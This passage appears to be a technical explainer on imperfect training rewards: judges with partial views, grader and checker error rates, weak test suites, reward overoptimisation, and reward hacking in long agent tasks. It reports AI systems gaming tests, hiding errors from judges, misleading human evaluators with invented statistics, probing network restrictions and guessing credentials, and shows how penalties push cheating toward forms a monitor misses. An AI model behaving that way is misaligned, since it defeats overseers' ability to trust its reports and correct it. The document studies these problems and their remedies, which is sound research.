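$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+E^{+}-E^{-}$$

If the same events always look the same to the judge, and the trainer assumes that the judge sees everything, unlimited comparisons lead training towards the policy with the highest J_obs. If that policy does not also have the highest true value, J, then it has a higher J_obs and a lower J than any policy that is best in truth but not by the judge's estimate. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be larger. Lang and colleagues prove that the judge must either overestimate it more, which they call *deceptive inflation*, or underestimate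 it less, which they call *overjustification* because the policy gives up some real value to make its work look good. Both can occur together.

Their main example is an agent that installs graphics software and can suppress error messages. Suppose an installation works half the time and success is worth 1. A failure with a visible error is worth −0.5, and one with a suppressed error is worth −0.7, because nobody knows to fix it. When the log contains no result, the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it skipped the installation, which is worth 0.

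| Behaviour | True average score | Average score as judged |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Install and suppress errors | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.07 |

Training on these judgements favours suppressing errors. Showing them would earn more reward only if the judge, on seeing a silent log, put the chance of a hidden failure above 71%. But a judge can also be too suspicious. If it assumes the agent did nothing when a successful installation produces no message, it will push the agent to write long logs that nobody wants to read.

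A trainer who knows what the judge believes can only partly correct for it. For example, a successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the trainer can learn only a weighted average of the values of those two outcomes from the judge's comparisons. A reward function that strongly favours suppressing errors can therefore fit the data as well as the true one. In four small simulations, correcting for the judge's beliefs produced the best policy three times, and Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

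The theorem doesn't quantify the loss, and the simulations used artificial judges on very short tasks. But the theorem does show that the problem can arise without intent by the agent or carelessness by the judge. A later section covers what a model may learn about its judge.

### AI graders and written rubrics

Developers increasingly replace raters with AI graders, which are cheaper and don't tire. Many give the grader a *rubric*, a list of specific requirements such as "the repair handles an empty input". The grader checks each requirement, and the reward can be the share of requirements that the answer meets. A rubric records the reasons that a bare choice leaves out, but it covers only the requirements that someone thought to write down.

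AI graders are less reliable on overall quality than on specific requirements. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts compared pairs of outputs for each of 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts' majority 75.3% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When experts said an output violated a rubric item, three AI graders agreed in 89% to 98% of cases. This range doesn't apply to items the experts considered satisfied, on which the graders behaved differently.

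*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked people and an AI grader whether each of 90 responses showed a particular fault. The grader agreed with a person 86.7% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. On narrow questions like these, replacing a person with an AI grader seems to reduce accuracy only slightly.

Agreement among AI graders is weaker evidence, because models with similar training may share the same errors. In the *TaP* sample, AI graders agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, more often than people did. In the co-scientist study, a majority vote of three graders reached 69.2% agreement with the experts, no better than the best single grader.

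### Checkers with an answer key

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used checkers for mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. For example, a checker may fail to recognise that 180 minutes is the same as 3 hours. On general science questions, one checker accepted only 47% of correct answers.

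Whether a checker rejects a correct answer depends on how the model writes it, so training also rewards notation that the checker can parse. The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. If a checker instead rejected a random 14% of correct answers, every policy's success rate would shrink by the same proportion, so the best policy would still rank first.

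Huang and colleagues then gave the rejected answers to AI models that compare an answer with the key. About one in six of these answers was correct. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the model accepted. The last column comes from a separate test with meaningless answers, such as a single bracket.

| Model used as checker | How it judges | Precision | Recall | Meaningless symbols accepted |
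|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Brief reasoning | 84% | 51% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Long reasoning | 79% | 59% | 22.7% |
| general-verifier | Trained to check; reasons first | 90% | 86% | 5.9% |
| xVerify-3B | Trained to check; gives only a verdict | 90% | 78% | 0.2% |

The model that reasoned at length before its verdict found more of the correct answers than the general model of the same size, but it was also easier to fool. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer can steer the reasoning, whereas a model that gives only a verdict has no intermediate text to steer. Larger models were usually harder to fool, though a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics still accepted 18.9% of the meaningless symbols as correct. All these models are old by current standards, so the rates show that the method can fail but don't estimate how often today's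 graders would be fooled.

### Passing the tests and being correct

The human developers who fixed the original bugs wrote most of the tests that SWE-bench uses to grade repairs. They wrote these tests to check their own fixes, so the tests may be unreliable for checking other people's fixes.

In one task, an agent must change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The correct fix converts the password to text first. The original test uses only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 repairs without the conversion passed. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests with help from AI models and applied them to 11,041 repairs that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 19.78% of these repairs, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

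Earlier studies cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) found lower rates, 7.8% and 12.75%, with different agents and methods. The newer tests may wrongly reject some repairs, although Yu and colleagues took steps to remove tests tied to one solution. If a fifth of passing repairs are wrong, a GRPO group with five passing attempts contains on average one wrong repair, which gets the same positive weight as the other four. Software engineers call a wrong repair that passes the tests an overfitting patch, a term that *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) traces to work from 2015 or earlier on automatic program repair.

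Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description. This sample overstates how common such flaws are, because OpenAI chose problems that models failed, but even if every other problem were sound, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the harder SWE-Bench Pro were broken.

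Tests leave out some parts of the goal. The evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written repairs without telling them who wrote each one. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the tests, after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing. Some of the rejected repairs didn't work or broke other code, and others were badly written. The adjustment was large, because the maintainers accepted only 68% of human repairs that the projects had already adopted. Expert review is therefore closer to the real goal than a test suite but much less consistent.

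These studies examined benchmarks for finished agents. Tests used as training rewards have the same weaknesses when they come from the same kind of source, and they may get less scrutiny.

### Which flaws better practice can fix

In their 2023 survey, Casper and colleagues sorted the problems of learning from human feedback into two groups. They called a problem *tractable* if better practice could fix it, and *fundamental* if fixing it would require a different kind of method. They listed 15 problems with feedback and reward models and judged eight of them fundamental, though they noted that the line between the groups is not sharp.

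| Problem | Verdict in 2023 | Reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Raters make careless mistakes | Tractable | Better working conditions and checks |
| Raters see only part of an episode | Tractable | Developers can show them all the model saw |
| Reward models are hard to evaluate | Tractable | Thorough testing, though expensive |
| Richer feedback takes more effort | Fundamental | The trade-off is unavoidable in practice |
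| People can't judge very hard tasks | Fundamental | Human ability is limited |
| People can be misled | Fundamental | Human error can't be eliminated |
| One reward can't represent a diverse society | Fundamental | A limit of AI alignment in general |

Later work makes two of the tractable problems look harder. A rater can realistically be shown all of a chat answer, but the repair agent's episode is 120,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. A rater who skims it sees only part of the episode, and Lang and colleagues show that a trainer can't always correct for what the rater missed.

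Thorough testing on a fixed set of answers is also not enough to show how well a reward model will work in training. Huang and colleagues trained a small checker further, which raised its precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. Yet the policy trained with it averaged 55.6% on mathematics benchmarks, while one trained with the original checker averaged 57.3%. The improved checker was easier to exploit during training.

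The cost of rich feedback is less of an obstacle now that an AI grader can check every attempt against a long rubric. This is consistent with the original verdict, because AI grading replaces human feedback, and people still have to write the rubrics or check that they are sound.

Answer keys and tests likewise avoid the limits of human judgement on some hard tasks, but they do not remove those limits. Careful review helps, but one round is not enough. Three experts had checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI's audit found the remaining flaws. When people disagree about a goal, a more accurate judge does not solve the problem, because someone still has to decide whose preferences the reward should follow.

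## What happens when training pushes hard on an imperfect reward?

A reward model is trained on people's comparisons of answers, and it is most reliable on answers similar to those. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards whichever answers score highest. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training makes both kinds more common. The score is a *proxy reward* that stands in for the *true goal*, which is what the developers want. If training continues long enough, the answers can get worse while the proxy reward keeps rising, a problem researchers call *overoptimisation*.

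### Why the highest scores are the least trustworthy

Suppose a reward model's score for a repair is the repair's true quality plus an independent random error, each with a standard deviation of 1. Among 100 repairs, the top-scoring one has an average score of about 3.5 but a true quality of only about 1.8, and random error accounts for the difference. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normally distributed errors, which is that the share of any gain in score that is real equals the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the score. If the error's variance is three times that of true quality, only a quarter of the gain is real.

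Errors of this kind exaggerate progress, but they never make training harmful, because part of every gain is real. Training makes answers worse only if the errors grow as answers become more unusual. For example, longer answers may have been better in all the comparisons that trained the reward model, so it gives them higher scores. The policy then writes answers longer than any that people compared, and the score keeps rising after the extra length stops being useful.

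### The founding experiment

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true goal. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

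They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the model unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To compare results at different stages, they measured how far the outputs had moved from those of the starting model, using the *KL divergence*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

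Here π(y) is the probability of answer y after optimisation and π₀(y) is its probability before. The divergence, measured in nats, is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves described the gold score:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

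The starting model's score is set to zero. The constant α determines the early gains, and β determines how quickly the reward model's failures cancel them. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d ≈ 2.7 with a gold score of 1.36. It returns to zero at d ≈ 7.4, where the trained model is no better than the starting model, and then goes negative. The best-of-n curve with the same values peaks at d = 1, or about 6 samples, and returns to zero at d = 2, or about 147 samples. In practice the constants differ between the two methods, so these figures don't show which method is better.

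Larger proxies reduced overoptimisation. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant across proxy sizes, while β fell as the proxy grew. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a small drop in β moves the peak a long way. In the example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the best score from 1.36 to 1.79. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance.

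The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. However, the experiment measures only how the proxy departs from the gold model. It leaves out any mistakes people make when judging answers, which would add to the problem.

### What later experiments have changed

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of data allows a developer to push. They treat the qualities of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the KL divergence, the gain in true quality is at most

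$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, the gain can grow with its square root, as in the early part of Gao's curves. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't help. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats.

Tests of the formula used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted dependence on M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The tests only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, so the formula may not give the right limit for a model that changes during training.

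In Gao's experiment, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters also reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, but this may not be true in general. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models with language models as judges. With judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, the policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at about step 130 and the one with 4 billion at about step 320. The two smallest policies were still close to their best at the end, around step 460. Larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but these peaks are measured in training steps rather than KL divergence, so they don't directly contradict Gao's result.

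### What the KL penalty does

Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises the average score minus τ times the KL divergence, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this rule is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}}{Z}$$

where r(y) is the proxy reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for r(y), which gives τ log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + τ log Z. Putting this into the training objective turns it into

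$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\tau\log Z-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so no other policy does as well as π\*.

The penalised policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends only on the answer's score. Two answers with the same score get the same boost, even if only one deserves it. The penalty protects against a bad answer only if it was rare to begin with and its score isn't too high.

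Suppose the repair agent starts with 30% correct repairs, which score 2, and 69.9% ordinary failures, which score 0. The remaining 0.1% are trick repairs, which don't work but score 6. The formula gives these results:

| Penalty strength τ | KL divergence (nats) | Average score | Correct repairs | Trick repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.61 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.14 | 53% | 1.3% |
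| 1 | 0.87 | 2.07 | 67% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.61 | 9% | 91% |

Weakening the penalty helps at first, because correct repairs replace ordinary failures. Weakening it further makes trick repairs dominant. The average score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the change.

In Gao's experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Runs with and without the penalty had about the same gold score at any given KL divergence, although the researchers warned that this could depend on their training settings. A strong penalty can also prevent real gains. When Raychev and colleagues varied the penalty's strength fifty-fold, the weakest setting produced the best stories according to their gold judge.

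Also, no fixed amount of divergence is safe for every model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. Training with the penalty was stable at learning rates that caused overoptimisation with the bonus. With the bonus, similar amounts of divergence came with severe overoptimisation in a 2.8-billion-parameter model but no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

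### When extreme errors are too common

The penalty discourages answers that the starting model would rarely give. It can fail completely if very large errors in the reward are not rare enough. A reward is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average reward, however high, while keeping its KL divergence from that model arbitrarily close to zero. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

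The proof uses a policy that makes a few extreme answers more likely and leaves the rest almost unchanged. Suppose the original policy's chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A new policy that scores above 1,000 in 1% of its answers raises the average by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original. A policy that scores above a million in one answer out of 100,000 raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the tail is thinner, so that the chance of a score above t is e^(−t), either change raises the average by about 10 and requires a divergence of about 10 nats.

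If true quality has thin tails and the extreme scores come from errors, such a policy is hardly better than the starting model, because a small divergence can't change average quality by much. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors have thin tails and are independent of true quality, weakening the penalty enough can raise true quality as high as one likes, provided that quality has no upper limit.

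Tests of two open reward models suggested that their scores have thin tails. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. A search for texts that exploit Starling found one scoring 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the Llama model would almost never write it. Training the Llama model to give that text in 1% of answers would require a divergence of 13 nats from the original model and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so rarer and larger errors could exist.

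Thin tails don't explain why Gao's gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect the scores fell because errors and quality are not independent, so the answers a reward model overrates most are often bad. Limiting scores to a fixed range, as a test suite does, prevents the heavy-tailed failure but not this one. In the repair example, the trick repairs still take over even though every score lies between 0 and 6. A limit can also distort the goal. For example, a trading program with capped rewards has no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

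### Why accurate judges can train worse policies

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it picks the better answer. In the repair example, only 0.2% of random pairs from the starting model include a trick repair. A reward model that misjudged all of those pairs and no others would still be 99.8% accurate, but a policy trained hard on it would produce correct repairs only 9% of the time.

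Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that a policy can fail when trained on the rewards that best fit the comparisons, even though the fit improves with more data. Training on pessimistic estimates, which assign low rewards where the comparisons provide little evidence, succeeds if the data cover what a good policy would do.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model that gives every correct repair 0.51 and every failure 0.50 is perfectly accurate, but it barely pushes the policy towards the correct ones. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance in scores across the policy's own answers. Cutting that variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold.

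One experiment used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and an existing reward model to define true quality. One proxy reward ranked all answers correctly but gave them scores that were close together. It improved the policy more slowly than proxies that correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. After the first pass through the data, the correlation with improvement in true quality was 0.83 for score variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

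The comparison covered only a few reward models, and including one whose scores were deliberately squeezed into a narrow range helps explain why the correlation with accuracy is negative. Accuracy still matters in longer runs, where true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell with the less accurate reward models. The best reward model also depends on the model being trained, because scores that clearly separate one model's answers may hardly separate another's.

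Raychev and colleagues found a similar mismatch when the judges were language models. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on test pairs than judges that gave only a verdict. But policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. Across all eight, their peak was higher by an average of 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two-thirds of head-to-head comparisons. In a related test, a judge saved partway through its training produced a better policy than the final version did, even though it was less accurate (79.2% versus 82.3%).

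The gold judge in that study also gave only verdicts and came from the same model family, so it may have favoured judges like itself. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the policies trained with verdict-only judges 52.5% of the time, which is too close to even to settle the matter. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. The safer conclusion is that a developer should test a judge by training a policy with it. Even a good result needs further checking, because in one setting 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only run began with the same line.

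### When training makes people worse judges

All these experiments used a model as the standard of truth. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when people judge the results. It used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and defended its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

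For the reading task, the researchers trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters against two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated how the evaluators checked code. The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the code, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training.

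| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were barely more accurate after training, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. In the first reading experiment, people did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the rise.

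Training had made the wrong answers more persuasive. The trained reading model supported them with consistent arguments and invented statistics, while the original model's arguments were often contradictory. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students relied on a few tests of their own, and faulty programs often passed all of them. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

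This matches Lang and colleagues' prediction that training on a judge with a partial view can increase the judge's overestimates. The models were small and the time limits tight, so the figures don't show how often experts with more time would be misled. But developers tend to check samples of their models' output quickly, and they could be misled in the same way. A method that almost perfectly detects deliberately planted faults in code did little better than chance on these models.

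### How much the remedies help

Stopping training early takes no extra resources and can preserve most of the quality that overoptimisation would destroy. In one of Raychev's runs, the policy trained with a trained reasoning judge rose to 803 Elo points and then fell to 501. An otherwise identical run with an untrained judge ended at 542, so the benefit of training the judge had disappeared by the end. But developers can't tell from the proxy reward when to stop. They need a separate, better measure of quality, and if they had one that was practical to use at scale, they could train on it.

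Collecting fresh judgements deals with the cause more directly, because the reward model is trained on answers the policy now produces. If a developer splits training into k equal rounds and refits the reward model before each, Gao's formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. In the earlier example, four rounds would raise the gold score at d ≈ 2.7 from 1.36 to 3.24. This assumes that every round works as well as the first.

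Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Beyond about 200 nats, the first round's policy fell below its starting score, while policies from the fourth round stayed above theirs. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The best results came from training the reward model on the judgements from all rounds and restarting the policy from the original model each time. Policies that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover. If people accept wrong answers more often after a model is trained, as they did in Wen's experiment, their fresh judgements will reward those answers again.

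An *ensemble* of several reward models can expose some errors without new judgements. Suppose three models score a trick repair at 6, 1 and 0. Their average is 2.3, which still beats a correct repair that all three score at 2. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recommends more cautious rules, such as using the lowest score, which would give the trick repair 0, or subtracting a penalty when the models disagree. These rules reduced overoptimisation even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, but they need at least one model that doesn't overrate the answer, and models that learn from the same raters may all overrate confident answers. In Wolf's experiments, averaging the models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one, though ensembles helped more when the reward models were larger. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial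 Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that running several models also takes more memory and computing.

Another approach, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best penalised policy to express the reward r(y) as τ log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant. The policy's own probabilities therefore imply a score for every answer. The constant is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry comparison. Developers can then adjust the policy directly until its implied scores fit people's choices.

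Training directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, is simpler but doesn't prevent overoptimisation, because the implied scores can be wrong in the same ways as a reward model's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the answers of models trained with DPO and similar methods. The win rate rose and then fell, following the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for a preference for long answers changed the results at each KL divergence but didn't remove the decline, and may have made it worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality can start to fall before training has completed one pass through the preference data.

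## Why are long tasks easier to cheat on, and does judging each step help?

The repair agent can earn a good score by fixing the program, or by leaving the fault in place and making the tests pass anyway. A judge who sees only the test result gives both attempts the same score. *Reward hacking* means scoring well in a way the developers did not intend, and training can reinforce it whether or not the agent has anything like an intention to deceive.

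The trick repairs in the previous section were single answers that a reward model overrated. Long tasks allow another kind of cheating, because an agent's early actions can change what the judge sees later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call a hack *multi-step* if it needed at least two steps and neither would have been enough alone. Suppose an agent has to write both a program and its tests. At decision 10 it writes correct but very easy tests, and at decision 50 it writes a poor program that passes them. Someone who checks the tests for errors finds none, and someone who runs them sees the program pass.

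### How length makes cheating easier

Longer tasks give the agent more opportunities to cheat. If one decision in 100 gives the agent a chance to affect the judge's evidence, 45% of 60-decision attempts contain at least one such chance, as do almost all 600-decision attempts.

Length also makes honest success rarer without necessarily making cheating harder. An agent that gets each decision right 95% of the time completes a 60-decision repair in 4.6% of honest attempts. A shortcut that needs only three correct decisions works 86% of the time. If the agent tries the shortcut once in 200 attempts, about 9% of its rewarded attempts use the shortcut. On a task of 120 decisions, honest success falls to 0.2%, and the shortcut accounts for two-thirds of rewarded attempts. GRPO makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in rewarded attempts, so on the longer task it mostly reinforces the shortcut.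 Real agents can recover from mistakes, so their honest success falls more slowly than this, but the shortcut's share of rewarded attempts still grows with task length.

Farquhar and colleagues add that long tasks lead agents into situations that no person has seen before. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Expert players first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. The rules of Go determine who won, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. With an imperfect judge, a surprising strategy that scores well may be brilliant or a hack, and people can't always tell which.

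### How often agents cheat

In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had hacked the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at research-engineering tasks, or 30%. On a broader set of software tasks, it did so in 8 of 1,087 attempts, or 0.7%. METR suggested that the rates might differ because the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks. Being able to see that code may therefore matter as much as the length of the task.

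Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model's rate of successful cheating during reinforcement learning was among the lowest of any recent model. But some training tasks that involved operating a computer accidentally rewarded guessing login credentials, and related hacking then appeared in tasks outside training. Anthropic audited all its computer-use tasks and removed the faulty ones from later runs.

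*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Even the lower rate would mean about 530 successes in a run as large as R1-Zero's, which had 5.3 million attempts. On coding tasks that had no honest solution, the same model cheated 37.5% of the time, or 20% when its instructions discouraged cheating. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, cheated 45% of the time, or 37.5% with those instructions.

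OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks. The flags cover more than reward hacking. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning, so some of the drop could reflect misconduct that is harder to detect.

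These rates run from 0.01% to 45% because they measure different things. Cheating seems rare in ordinary training and use, and much more common when a task exposes its scoring or can't be done honestly. All the figures count only cheating that someone caught. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audit has limited coverage of very long tasks, so low average rates are least informative about the tasks where hacking is hardest to spot.

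### Why penalties can favour hidden cheating

One remedy is to run a monitor on every attempt and subtract reward when it detects a hack. Suppose the repair agent has three strategies, two of which are shortcuts, and the monitor detects only one of the shortcuts.

| Strategy | Share of attempts at the start | Average reward without a penalty | Average reward with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 97.9% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
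| Shortcut the monitor detects | 2% | 1 | −1 |
| Shortcut the monitor misses | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |

Without a penalty, the two shortcuts earn the same reward, and the detectable one takes over most of the attempts because it starts out 20 times as common. With the penalty, the detectable shortcut disappears and the other becomes the highest-scoring strategy. Training can then raise that shortcut from one attempt in 1,000 until it displaces honest repairs, while the monitor reports almost no cheating.

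Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, produced this effect in a very small language model. One of their tasks asks simple questions, such as the colour of a banana, and a deliberate flaw in the reward gives a bonus for using any of four emphatic words. A monitor flags three of these words, including "actually", but misses "indeed". The model often used both "actually" and "indeed" when there was no penalty for flagged words, and used "indeed" consistently once there was one.

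A contributor to the online discussion *anthropic has some alignment problems* disputes that an imperfect monitor must fail in this way, comparing monitoring to policing, which deters crime without catching every offender. In the repair example, suppose a hack earns 1 if it goes undetected and −1 if the monitor catches it. With a detection rate of q, hacking earns 1 − 2q on average, which exceeds the 0.3 earned by acting honestly only if q is below 35%. A monitor that catches half of all hacks at random would therefore be enough to make hacking less rewarding than honesty.

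The argument depends on the monitor's misses being unpredictable. If the monitor always misses the same kind of hack, a model that makes millions of attempts will find it. The contributor recognises this and suggests monitors that investigate, set traps and change over time. Neither side has good evidence about how predictable real monitors' misses are. Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties would fail and did not measure how often penalties fail in practice.

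### Confining what flagged attempts teach

Ward and colleagues propose to leave the reward alone and use the monitor to control which part of the model learns from each attempt. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new neurons to every layer of a trained model and freezes the rest. One set, called *retain*, is meant to hold the wanted behaviour, and the other, called *forget*, is meant to hold the hacking. Training then works as follows:

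1. The model attempts a task with both sets switched on and receives the ordinary reward, hacks included.
2. If the monitor doesn't flag the attempt, the update changes both sets.
3. If the monitor flags the attempt, the update changes only the forget set, at double strength.
4. In parallel, the model trains on separate tasks that offer no way to cheat, with only the retain set switched on.
5. After training, the developers delete the forget set.

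The doubling in the third step keeps the monitor from acting as a hidden penalty. Without it, a flagged attempt would reinforce its behaviour less than an unflagged attempt with the same reward, because it changes half as many of the new parameters. The model would then still learn to favour hacks that the monitor misses.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model also returned the test that checked its answer. The model could cheat in three ways, only one of which the monitor could detect. With a reward penalty, the model stopped using the detectable way but cheated in an undetectable way on about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, the complete model cheated in the detectable way on up to 38% of attempts, but deleting the forget set cut cheating of all kinds to 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before training. On a version of the puzzles that didn't allow cheating, the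 model with the forget set deleted also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the model before training. When the researchers updated both sets on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the gain comes from separating the updates.

It is less clear why GRAFT also suppresses hacks that the monitor never detects, since these still change the retain set. In the puzzle experiment, the model had already found an easy hack that earned full reward, so finding others could not increase its reward. This matches the first column of rewards in the table above, where the common shortcut crowds out the rare one. But this explanation doesn't fit some experiments with a 135-million-parameter model, which kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget set may absorb what the model learns from these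 hacks, but they call their evidence for this weak.

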